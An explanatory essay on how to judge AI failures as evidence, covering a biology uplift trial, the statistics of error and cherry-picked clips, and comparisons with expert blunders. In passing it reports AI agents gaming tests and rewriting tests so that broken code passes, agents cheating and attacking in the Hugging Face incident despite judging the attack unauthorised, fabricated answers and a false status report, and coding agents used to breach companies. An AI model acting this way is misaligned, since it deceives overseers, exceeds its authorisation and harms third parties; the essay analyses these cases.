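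AISI's range allows a rough comparison of this argument with the one about repeated attempts. If its 32 steps were equally hard and independent, completing all of them 30 per cent of the time would imply a success rate of about 96 per cent at each step. A plan of 100 such steps would succeed only about 2 per cent of the time. But an attacker would have a 21 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 90 per cent chance in a hundred. The length of a plan is therefore a much smaller obstacle when an attacker can easily start again than when failure has serious consequences.

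An agent that can correct its own mistakes does better still. If it notices every failed step and can repeat that step once, its success rate per step rises from 99 to 99.99 per cent, and the 100-step plan works 99 per cent of the time. Trivial failures are relevant to danger when they show that a system doesn't correct its mistakes. The voice model that insisted on a ten-minute run did not correct itself even when the user told it that it was wrong, and an agent that behaved this way would not get far in a long plan. Some steps also can't be repeated. For example, a deleted file may be gone for good, and a noisy break-in may alert the defenders.

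### Novices in a laboratory

A large biology experiment gives people who doubt this view better evidence than any failure at arithmetic. Governments and AI companies worry that language models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Models do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, often better than experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps novices do laboratory work.

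Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, without teachers. The participants had to work out how to do five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, while the other 76 had only the internet. The researchers judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

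Of the 77 people with access to AI, 4 completed the three central laboratory tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The models had scored highly on written tests, but the group using them did not do better in the laboratory. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

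But so few people finished that the experiment couldn't detect much. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they would have had only a 36 per cent chance of getting a statistically significant result if AI had doubled the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

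The trial therefore counts against the claim that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists. It gives less support to Margolis's inference, because much of the difficulty was in handling equipment, keeping samples clean and judging the health of cells by eye, and a chatbot's mistakes about letters or grass are not evidence about those skills.

Inexperienced people may get much more help from AI when the whole task takes place on a computer. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes a man with almost no hacking ability who used Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents to break into at least 14 companies. Security researchers obtained the logs of more than a thousand sessions, in which his instructions were vague and full of typos. He apparently made no money, and he had asked one of the agents to improve his CV, which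 contained his real name. This is a single case that came to light partly because he was careless, so it can't show how often such attempts succeed, but it does show that other people can get hurt even when neither the user nor the AI is especially sensible.

### Random and systematic errors

Repeated attempts help if a model's errors are random, so that they vary from one attempt to the next, but not if they are systematic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two kinds of error separately by giving models the same questions at least 30 times each. They used a standard formula from statistics:

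error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging a model's answers, and variance is how much the answers scatter around that average. If a model picks the wrong option B every time, all of its error is bias, but if it jumps between A, B, C and D, a large share of its error is variance. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small reasoning models from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. This pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions alone doesn't explain it. On easy questions, the random share of errors was smaller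 for larger Qwen3 models than for smaller ones. On the hardest questions it tended to be larger, though this trend was less clear.

From this, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That offers some reassurance to people who fear a machine carrying out a long hostile plan, because random errors accumulate over many steps. It doesn't reassure people worried about deliberate misuse, because an attacker who can try repeatedly benefits from random failures. Also, the paper's measure of incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random, not the amount. A model with 40 units of error, a quarter of it random, has more random error (10 units) than a model with 10 units of error, three-quarters of it random (7.5 units), but the second model counts as more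 incoherent.

The researchers make an exception for models whose training rewards the wrong thing. In those models, they expect systematic error to dominate as the models improve. Their own tasks had clear right answers, so they could assume that training had aimed the models at roughly the right target. The Hugging Face incident looks partly like the exception. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind its research model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, and hundreds of agents then spent days trying to cheat. Their confusion and their quarrels over each other's work resemble a hot mess, but they consistently worked toward the same goal.

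### Wrong goals that look like incompetence

A system that has learned the wrong goal can also appear stupid. In *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, on the blog Thing of Things, Ozy Brennan imagines a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may have bad aim, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because every soldier in its training data wore one, and the child was wearing a hat. An observer would see a terrible mistake in both cases, but better aim would make the drone safer for children in the first case and deadlier in the second.

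Brennan uses "goal" as shorthand for what training has rewarded, without implying that AI systems are conscious. On this view, a chatbot that invents a fact may be able to write "I don't know", but training rewarded it for lucky guesses and never for admitting ignorance. Likewise, a coding agent that rewrites a test so its faulty program passes may be able to leave the test alone. Anyone who takes such behaviour as proof of inability will underestimate the system.

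The argument fits some trivial failures better than others. The voice model could have said that it had no timer, so its cheerful report of a ten-minute run may well reflect what training rewarded. Its miscount of the letters in "seventeen" has a simpler explanation, which is that the model had no direct access to the letters. A reader of Brennan's post objects that if every departure from what people want counts as misalignment, then so does every ordinary software bug. The objection is fair, so anyone who blames a failure on a wrong goal needs evidence that the system had the relevant ability or knowledge and did something else.

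That evidence exists for some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI quotes one that wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then referred back to the goal of solving the task. According to The Journal, another called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to join. These records may not fully show how the agents reached their decisions, but they make it hard to argue that the attack happened because the agents were too stupid to recognise the problem.

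## What one chosen example can prove

A single failure can be strong evidence or almost worthless, depending on how it reached the person who sees it. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable an observation is under one hypothesis as under another. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

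Suppose an AI system is either reliable, failing one easy question in 1,000, or unreliable, failing one in ten. If someone picks an easy question at random, asks it once and gets a wrong answer, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.001, or 100 to 1 in favour of "unreliable". A person who had thought the system ten times as likely to be reliable as unreliable should now think it ten times as likely to be unreliable as reliable.

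### Failures that people choose to post

A viral clip reaches its viewers in another way. Suppose 10,000 people each ask one easy question, and only those who get a wrong answer post it. If the system fails with probability f and n people ask, the chance that somebody posts a failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The table shows how this changes the evidence.

| People who ask | Chance of a posted failure if the system is reliable | Chance if it is unreliable | Likelihood ratio |
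|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| 10 | 1% | 65% | 65 |
| 100 | 9.5% | almost 100% | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 |

If 10,000 people question either system, someone will almost certainly post a failure, so a posted failure is very weak evidence of which system it came from. ChatGPT has far more than 10,000 users, so clips of its mistakes would circulate even if it were much more reliable than the better system in this example.

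The number of failures would be more informative, since the reliable system should produce about 10 and the unreliable one about 1,000. But a viewer who has seen five funny clips doesn't know how many others exist or how many people got a correct answer and posted nothing.

A genuine clip proves that the system sometimes fails. That refutes any claim that it never does, and it may be all that matters if an attacker can choose the input. But the clip shows very little about how often the system fails. Impressive successes also show little about how often it succeeds, because companies choose which ones to publish, and a published solution to a hard problem doesn't show how many attempts it took.

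### Counting the attempts

The simplest remedy is to report every attempt, including the ones the AI gets right, which a comedian has no reason to publish. Felix Wunderlich's test of the car wash question was better evidence than the post that inspired it because he published both the right and the wrong answers.

Repeated attempts also show how little a few correct answers prove. The highest failure rate f at which a system would still get through n independent attempts without a failure 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

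(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly f = 3/n.

By what statisticians call the *rule of three*, 100 attempts without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. The approximation is rough for small numbers, and the exact limit after ten attempts without a failure is 26 per cent. The five models that answered the car wash question correctly all ten times could therefore still get it wrong about one time in four. A single correct answer, which people often post in reply to a clip, rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 3,000 attempts in a row without a mistake, all under the same conditions, and the test would have to start again whenever the company changed the model.

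A trick that works for anyone also restores some of the information lost when someone picks a single example to post, because viewers can try it themselves and the poster can't hide what they find. Suppose three viewers ask the system the question in fresh conversations and all get a wrong answer. If the system failed at random once in 1,000 attempts, this would happen one time in a billion, so they can conclude that the question itself makes the system more likely to fail.

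A single failed question isn't enough to estimate how many others are like it. Someone who tries a thousand easy questions may find one that a system always gets wrong, and everyone who repeats that question will confirm the failure. To estimate how common such questions are, researchers have to write or choose them before seeing the answers. Moving the car wash scenario to a petrol station and a tyre shop had this advantage, and the models failed there too.

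### How much an easy mistake should count

A critic could accept all this and still object that the clips show systems failing at absurdly easy tasks, which should count for more than ordinary mistakes. This is right for people, and a formula that psychologists use to analyse exams shows by how much. In the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

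p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

Someone whose ability equals the difficulty of the question has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. The table compares a weaker person (θ = 0) with a stronger one (θ = 2).

| Question | Weaker person fails | Stronger person fails | What a failure favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −2) | 11.9% | 1.8% | Low ability, 6.6 to 1 |
| Hard (b = 2) | 88.1% | 50% | Low ability, 1.8 to 1 |

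The easy failure is much stronger evidence because able people hardly ever make such mistakes, whereas they often fail hard questions.

Unlike a failure, a success is stronger evidence when the question is hard. A right answer to the hard question favours high ability by 4.2 to 1, compared with only 1.1 to 1 for the easy question. Two right answers to hard questions therefore outweigh one wrong answer to an easy question, leaving odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of high ability. So even if machines were just like people, it would be a mistake to count the failure at spelling and ignore the successes at mathematics.

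The model also assumes that everyone finds the same questions easy. Someone with an ability of 6 would fail the easy question about once in 3,000 attempts. If a system keeps solving very hard problems and failing very easy ones, it's more plausible that the scale doesn't fit the system than that its ability is somewhere in between.

Failing a question that people find easy carries no extra weight if people and machines don't share a scale of difficulty. Suppose every question is equally likely to be easy for the machine (b = −2) or hard for it (b = 2), regardless of how hard people find it. A weak system then fails 50 per cent of the time (the average of 11.9 and 88.1) and a strong one 26 per cent (the average of 1.8 and 50). A failure therefore favours low ability by 1.9 to 1, whether people find the question easy or hard.

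Partial agreement between people and machines preserves less of the extra weight than one might expect.

| Share of questions on which people and the machine agree about difficulty | Weight of failing one that people find easy | Weight of failing one that people find hard |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 75% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Even if people judge a question's difficulty correctly nine times out of ten, a failure on a question they judged easy is less than half as strong as evidence as it first seemed. This is because the wrong answer is itself a sign that the question was hard for the machine.

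### Do machines find the same questions easy?

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, measured this with 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from an international school test. They gave each question to about 42 adults on average and defined its difficulty as the share who got it wrong. In August 2023 they asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, each question once. It got 82 per cent right, more than the average person, but it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty. Human difficulty explained 0.2 per cent of the variation in its results, so on these questions, knowing how easy people found a question barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would get it right.

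That result came from one old model on one kind of test. Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported a more mixed result in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). Models of that period tended to do better on questions that people found easy, but no questions were easy enough for users to count on a correct answer.

The questions that are hard for newer models also only partly match those that are hard for people. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, more than 4,000 questions from medical, English-language and American college-admission exams. They treated the models as a class of students, used the Rasch model to estimate how difficult each question was for the class, and compared this with its difficulty for real students. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the order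 of difficulty is the same for both groups and 0 if the orders are unrelated, ranged from 0.13 for the medical questions to 0.39 for mathematics.

These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because many questions were so easy for the models that their results can't rank those questions by difficulty. For 76 per cent of the medical questions, more than 90 per cent of the models answered correctly, and these included most of the questions that students found hardest. Questions that were easy for students but hard for models matter more for trivial failures, and they were very rare. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, at most 1.3 per cent in any exam were answered wrongly by more than half of the models. That measure would miss a mistake that only one or two models make. Still, it suggests that ordinary exam questions that are easy for people are usually easy for language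 models too, so a failure on one of them would still carry some extra weight.

Other studies also find partial agreement between what is difficult for humans and for models. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of 0.34 between human ratings of the difficulty of mathematics problems and their difficulty for 35 models, based on the models' answers. The human ratings may differ from how often people actually fail. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes earlier research in which models preserved much of the human order of difficulty, though how much varied widely between subjects and tests.

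*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pools studies of AI systems that mark children's short answers, also found that questions on which human markers disagreed were not reliably harder for the models to mark. However, disagreement between markers is a different kind of difficulty, since it often means that the marking rules are vague. The study attributes the models' trouble partly to children's spelling and to tokenization, neither of which affects human markers much.

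How much weight a failure on an easy question deserves therefore depends on the question. Miscounting the letters in "seventeen" should count for little as evidence about general ability, because tokenization makes that question hard for a language model. Failing the car wash question should count for more, because tokenization doesn't explain it. But even that failure should be judged by how often strong and weak models fail such questions, which may be quite different from how often clever and foolish people would.

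### How people generalise from a mistake

People seldom make this adjustment. Dreyfuss and Raux use the name *human projection* for the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for a machine. In their model, the difficulty that someone expects a task to have for an AI system is

λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the system),

where λ runs from 0 for someone who ignores human difficulty to 1 for someone who relies on it completely. Axios's complaint that viewers draw very broad conclusions from very narrow failures fits a high λ, because someone who projects fully will take a letter-counting mistake as a sign of low ability in general.

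To test this, they paid 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT had answered particular mathematics questions correctly, and 222 others to predict the same about a randomly chosen person. The first group expected ChatGPT to succeed about 90 per cent of the time on the easiest questions and 65 per cent on the hardest. Their average estimate, 80 per cent, was close to ChatGPT's actual success rate, but that rate hardly changed with difficulty, so the group overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

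Participants then saw how ChatGPT had done on one other question and could revise a prediction. As the Rasch model would suggest for a person, they lowered their estimates more after an easy failure than after a hard one, and raised them more after a hard success than after an easy one. Both effects were statistically significant, but the extra drop after an easy failure was small. Each additional point of difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 100, reduced the drop after a failure by 0.076 percentage points. The easy and hard failures in the experiment were about 68 points apart, so the drop was roughly 5 percentage points larger after an easy failure. The same calculation for successes gives a difference of about 13 percentage points.

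Projection can therefore make people trust a system too much as well as too little. Dreyfuss and Raux had another group of participants divide problems between people and an AI system. The AI was right on 66 per cent of both easy and hard problems, while people were right on 78 per cent of the easy ones and 23 per cent of the hard ones. The best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. This policy will seem strange to someone who thinks of ability as a single quantity, because they would expect a system that beats people at hard problems to beat them at easy ones too.

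The participants made 60 practice choices, with feedback after each, before they chose a policy. When the researchers named the AI Morgan and presented it as human-like, 34 per cent gave it all the work. When the researchers described the same AI as a "black box", only 15 per cent did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55 to 73 per cent. This comparison involved just 117 people. In an earlier, larger sample, the "black box" description also reduced the share who gave the AI all the work, but it didn't raise the share who chose the best policy. The researchers think those participants hadn't realised which problems people found hard.

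### Mistakes that look unreasonable

Their other experiment is closer to what happens when people watch a clip. It used Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey picks its answers from a collection that people have already checked, so its typical mistake is to give sound advice about something the user didn't ask about. If two parents ask which brand of car seat to buy, it might tell one where to install the seat and recommend baby food to the other. Both answers are useless, but a person might make the first mistake.

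The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with a chatbot. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. Half of the participants saw useless answers that other parents had judged fairly reasonable misunderstandings, and the other half saw unreasonable ones. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75 per cent more among those who saw the unreasonable mistakes. Afterwards, 39 per cent of that group asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 per cent used it, compared with 3.3 per cent. Those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people, so the requests for a link are better evidence.

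Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the participants read too much into the strange mistakes, because a matching program that is accurate overall can still make errors no person would. The argument is convincing for Dewey, whose workings the researchers could partly inspect, though its users couldn't. They don't claim that projection is irrational. In their model, projection (λ) increases as a person's information about the machine gets less reliable, so someone who knows nothing about it will fall back on what they know about people. Learning about each task separately would avoid false generalisations but take much longer.

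An unreasonable mistake can also be less harmful than a reasonable one. A parent who asks about car seats and gets advice about baby food will notice the mistake at once, but might not notice a plausible wrong answer. Users who abandon a system over its unreasonable mistakes but tolerate its reasonable ones may therefore be worrying about the wrong errors.

### Expecting too much from a success

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied generalisations across many more subjects. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that included law, chemistry, logic puzzles and literature.

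For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the participants didn't change their minds at all, so people evidently don't judge the whole system by every answer. To collect enough cases in which they did generalise, the researchers trained a program to find pairs that were likely to change someone's estimate. The full set of judgements therefore overstates how often people generalise.

Mistakes had more influence than successes. Across 10,000 random pairs, the program predicted that seeing a wrong answer would change someone's estimate 46 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for a right answer. In one example, seeing a model correctly answer a basic question about colour does little to change expectations about a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer makes a change more likely. The Rasch calculation similarly gives more weight to failure on an easy question than to success,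 which is nearly worthless as evidence.

The researchers also consider what happens when people use such inferences to decide which tasks to give a model. They imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. People who see the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with simpler single-variable problems too. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it will get a third of them wrong. The first model will make no mistakes if people use it only for arithmetic, even though it can do less.

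The researchers found something similar when they compared eight real models with people's predicted expectations. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched expectations best for users who would rely on an answer if they were at least 50 per cent confident in it, but worst for users who required 99 per cent confidence, because its successes had made people too sure of it. The differences at the 99 per cent level were small, with all eight scores between 0.379 and 0.392, and these were the models of 2023. But the result shows a use for trivial failures that critics of broad conclusions overlook. A person who has seen a system do brilliant work may assume that it can also do simple things, and one absurd mistake is enough to show that this isn't guaranteed.

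### An experiment that found no extra penalty

The experiments so far suggest that mistakes on easy tasks put people off an AI tool more than mistakes on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues registered this prediction before collecting the data for *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026). They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants could then bid for the chance to use it on further diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool got it right.

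People bid less the more mistakes they saw the tool make, averaging 27 cents after one mistake, 24 after three and 21 after five. But whether the mistakes were on simple or complex diagrams made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after mistakes on simple diagrams and 25 after mistakes on complex ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161).

The conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux may arise partly because the effect was too small for the diagram experiment to detect. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment, a failure on an easy problem lowered people's estimates by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. A 5-point difference in the chance of winning 50 cents is worth 2.5 cents, which is within the diagram experiment's margin of error. Anthis and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so they could easily have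 missed one half that size.

The two experiments also measured different things. Anthis and colleagues asked participants before and after the experiment how useful they expected AI to be for them, and mistakes on easy tasks lowered those expectations more than mistakes on hard ones (p = 0.036). Perhaps people think less of a tool that fails at simple things but don't change their bids much when they have money at stake. Expected usefulness was a secondary measure, so this finding is weaker evidence than the main result.

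The researchers offer another explanation, based on how predictable the tool seemed. A calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's, since it is very good at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but nobody minds because everyone knows what it can do. In the experiment, all the mistakes fell at one end of the range of difficulty, so participants could see where the tool was weak. If mistakes on simple tasks put people off mainly by making a system seem unpredictable, a pattern that is easy to learn should remove much of the penalty. Anthis and colleagues haven't tested this yet, but they suggest an experiment in which the mistakes follow a pattern that is hard to spot.

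The participants also saw all ten attempts, so they knew how often the tool had succeeded. The people in the mathematics experiment saw only one result before they revised their estimates, and a viewer of a clip typically sees one failure. When people have so little information about a system, it makes sense for them to judge its mistake by what the same mistake would mean in a person. More information doesn't always change how they judge it. After 60 rounds of feedback, a third of those who worked with "Morgan" still gave it every problem.

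Familiarity with AI may matter too. In the diagram experiment, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy mistakes than after five hard ones, while people who did so more often showed no such difference. Anthis and colleagues found this by searching many comparisons. They corrected for that, but another study would need to confirm the result. An effect of familiarity would also fit the dates of the experiments. Dreyfuss and Raux collected their predictions about ChatGPT in late 2023. By 2026, many people had heard that chatbots can't count the letters in "strawberry" and had perhaps stopped expecting them to fail at the same tasks as people.

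## Whether skilled people are fooled in the same way

People who defend AI systems often respond to a clip of a silly mistake with a story about an expert who made one. Magicians have deceived a physicist, and a world chess champion has overlooked checkmate. Nobody concludes that the physicist knew no physics or that the champion couldn't play chess. The defenders argue that, by the same reasoning, one absurd answer doesn't prove that a machine lacks ability.

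One lapse by an expert counts for little when we have other evidence of their skill, such as the examinations a radiologist has passed and the thousands of scans they have read. The same reasoning applies to a machine only if it also has a record of success that memorised answers or shortcuts can't explain. Stories of human mistakes are also selected, as clips of AI failures are. Chess players remember one blunder out of millions of games because a world champion made it. Such stories can show that an expert may fail at something simple, but not how often experts do.

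### Missing what is in plain view

In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. A CT scan is a stack of thin slices that the radiologist scrolls through. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into a few slices of one scan. Only four radiologists noticed it, according to *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, a later study of the same effect. Eye tracking indicated that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. With so small a sample, the share of all radiologists who would notice the gorilla could be anywhere from about 5 to 37 per cent.

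Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice an unexpected object while attending to something else. Expertise seems to give some protection. None of the novices who searched the same scans saw the gorilla. Skilled basketball players also notice the gorilla more often than beginners in a well-known video where a person in a gorilla suit walks through a basketball game. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* argues that expertise can also make the blindness worse.

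*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review that found five such studies in radiology, notes that some of them used objects a doctor ought to report, such as a large breast mass. One could object that the radiologists who missed the gorilla did nothing wrong because their task was to find nodules, but that objection doesn't apply to these studies. The review also describes evidence that radiologists who have found one abnormality are less likely to notice another. This resembles the salience bias of language models described earlier, although nobody has shown that the causes are similar.

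The chess blunder is closer to a trivial failure, because the expert failed at the task he was attempting. On 27 November 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, was playing the program Deep Fritz in Bonn and could have forced a draw. Instead he moved his queen and got up to leave the stage. The program then checkmated him in one move, a threat that club players learn to check for.

In ChessBase's *How could Kramnik overlook the mate?* (2006), Kramnik says that he wasn't tired, had calculated the line many times and had rechecked it after each move. He called the oversight "some kind of blackout" and said that it had never happened to him before. Alexander Roshal, a chess trainer and editor, suggested that Kramnik missed the mate because of where White's knight stood. The queen could give checkmate only because the knight protected it, and the knight was on a square where players almost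 never see it in this kind of attack. Roshal thought Kramnik would have seen the threat at once if the knight had been on a more usual square. A grandmaster who was commentating also missed the mate and began to discuss White's other options.

ChessBase sells Deep Fritz, so it had a reason to play up the game, but *Kramnik Misses Mate in One* (Shahade, 2006), written for an American chess magazine, gives a similar account. Shahade adds that players find backward knight moves hard to see, and the knight in this game protected the queen by covering a square behind itself. Nobody tested these explanations. If they are right, Kramnik missed a familiar danger because it took an unfamiliar form. KataGo's creator suspects the same cause for that program's trouble with large rings of stones.

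### Tricks aimed at experts

In 1979, Washington University in St. Louis opened a laboratory for psychical research with $500,000 from James McDonnell, the chairman of an aircraft company. Two teenage magicians, Steve Shaw and Mike Edwards, volunteered as subjects and pretended to bend metal with their minds. They were secretly working with James Randi, an older magician who exposed false claims of psychic powers. Randi called the hoax Project Alpha, and The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Project Alpha* reports that it involved more than 160 hours of experiments.

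The magicians used simple methods. The researchers measured each spoon before and after a session but identified the spoons with paper tags on loops of string. The magicians complained that the tags got in the way, took them off, and put them back on different spoons, so the measurements for each tag changed. When the researchers gave them pictures in stapled envelopes, the magicians prised out the staples with their fingernails, looked, and pushed the staples back into the same holes.

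Peter Phillips, the physicist who directed the laboratory, gives his side in *The Project Alpha Papers* (2015), an archive of documents. He admits that in 1981 the laboratory reported apparent psychic effects that were tricks. But he took Randi's advice that summer, the staff introduced strict controls, and the effects vanished. The laboratory stopped working with the pair in 1982, before Randi announced the hoax in January 1983. The Skeptic's Dictionary says that the magicians fooled the scientists for four years, but those years include a long period when their tricks no longer worked. Phillips has a reputation to defend, but the laboratory presented its controlled experiments at a conference in August 1982, five months before the announcement.

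Project Alpha supports the argument less than it first appears to. Phillips was trained in physics, not in detecting sleight of hand, which is why Randi had offered to help. The researchers also chose to be trusting at first, to see what the volunteers could do before imposing strict conditions. The hoax therefore shows that intelligent people can be easy to deceive outside their own field, but it is not evidence that they lose their skills within it.

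Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email in 2025, even though online security is his field. He runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people when their data has leaked, and he discusses scams on the radio every week when he is at home. When the email arrived, he was in London, where he had spent part of the previous day at the National Cyber Security Centre discussing logins that resist phishing. The email seemed to come from Mailchimp, which sends out his newsletter, and led him to believe that he would lose the ability to send it. Hunt describes in *A Sneaky Phish Just Grabbed my Mailchimp Mailing List* how he followed the link to a fake site and entered his password and a one-time code.

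Hunt's password manager hadn't filled in his password, which should have warned him that the address was wrong. He carried on because this also happens when real companies move their login pages, as they often do. Moments after entering the code, he realised his mistake and changed the password, but an automated program had already copied about 16,000 subscriber records. He blames mainly jet lag and an email that conveyed just enough urgency. He had recognised a great many similar emails before, but attackers have an advantage because, if they send enough emails, one will eventually reach an expert at a bad moment.

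### The same test for people and machines

These stories compare people and machines on different tasks. A few studies have given both the same one.

McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic conditions to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery carried a slightly larger immediate risk but a clear advantage in life expectancy over five years, according to *Flipping Patients and Frames*, which retells the study. Some participants saw the results as chances of living and others as chances of dying. All three groups, including the physicians, found surgery substantially more attractive when they read about living, even though a 90 per cent chance of living is the same as a 10 per cent chance of dying.

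As evidence that something very simple can sway experts, the study is better than any of the anecdotes, because nobody distracted these physicians or lied to them, the question was a medical one, and the sample was large. Its limits are that the physicians were imagining themselves as patients rather than treating anyone, and that neither choice was wrong in itself, so one can see the mistake only by comparing the groups.

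Four decades later, Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, tried the same change of wording on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which they had told to answer as clinicians. The models recommended surgery 75 per cent of the time when given survival statistics and 12 per cent when given mortality statistics. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, the researchers had expected such biases because models learn from human writing. If that is the cause, sharing the mistake with doctors doesn't show that the models weigh risks as doctors do.

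Researchers have also tried the reverse, showing people photographs that were altered to fool machines. Software can make small changes to the pixels of a picture of a cat until a computer vision program classifies it as a dog. MIT Technology Review's *Human brains and AIs can be hacked with these weird tweaked photos* (2018) reports that researchers had produced the first such pictures that also fool people. The headline overstates the result. The alterations shifted participants' judgements when they saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, but someone who has time to look usually isn't fooled. The altered cat in the article also looks oddly like a dog, so a person who says "dog" is partly responding to something really in the picture.

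People also get the car wash question wrong. After testing 53 models, Wunderlich had the polling company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question, with the same two options, and 71.5 per cent said "drive". In ten attempts each, seven models did better than that, and GPT-5 roughly matched it with seven correct answers. Wunderlich writes that people did better than 48 of the models, but his results show 46.

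With 10,000 answers, the survey's sampling error is less than one percentage point, but careless answers could still make it inaccurate. Rapidata lets mobile app users answer short surveys instead of watching advertisements, and they gain nothing by answering correctly. Some probably tapped a button without reading. Random taps would be wrong half the time, so if everyone else answered correctly, 57 per cent of people would have had to tap at random to produce all the errors. That seems high, so some people probably did misjudge the question, or thought it asked whether such a short drive is worth the trouble. More attentive people do better, as the human raters did on the paired questions described earlier.

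The percentages for people and models also measure different things. Each person answered once, so 71.5 per cent is the share of people who were right, whereas GPT-5's 70 per cent is how often one model was right. A typical person who understands that the car has to be there will presumably answer correctly every time, while GPT-5's answer appears to vary between attempts.

A single failure can still give the wrong impression of a good model, as it would of Kramnik. In a later poll by Opper, GPT-5.5 chose to drive, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, which slightly outperformed the human raters on the paired questions, recommended walking and warned about engine wear.

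### How human mistakes differ

Even if people and machines sometimes make the same mistake, their mistakes may follow different patterns. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that this difference matters more than how often either goes wrong. They observe that people tend to err at the edge of their knowledge. Human errors also cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often say "I don't know" when asked about calculus. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and others can anticipate this.

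They write that language models make mistakes seemingly at random and with full confidence. A model might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus problem wrong. A business owner who uses a model has to be sure both that it understands what makes a product profitable and that it "won't forget what money is".

Kramnik's blunder fits the description of machine mistakes better than that of human mistakes, because he was rested, confident and well within his knowledge when he made it. Schneier and Sanders allow for such cases, but say that they are rare in people and often a sign of a more serious problem. Kramnik said it was his first such blunder, which supports the claim that they are rare.

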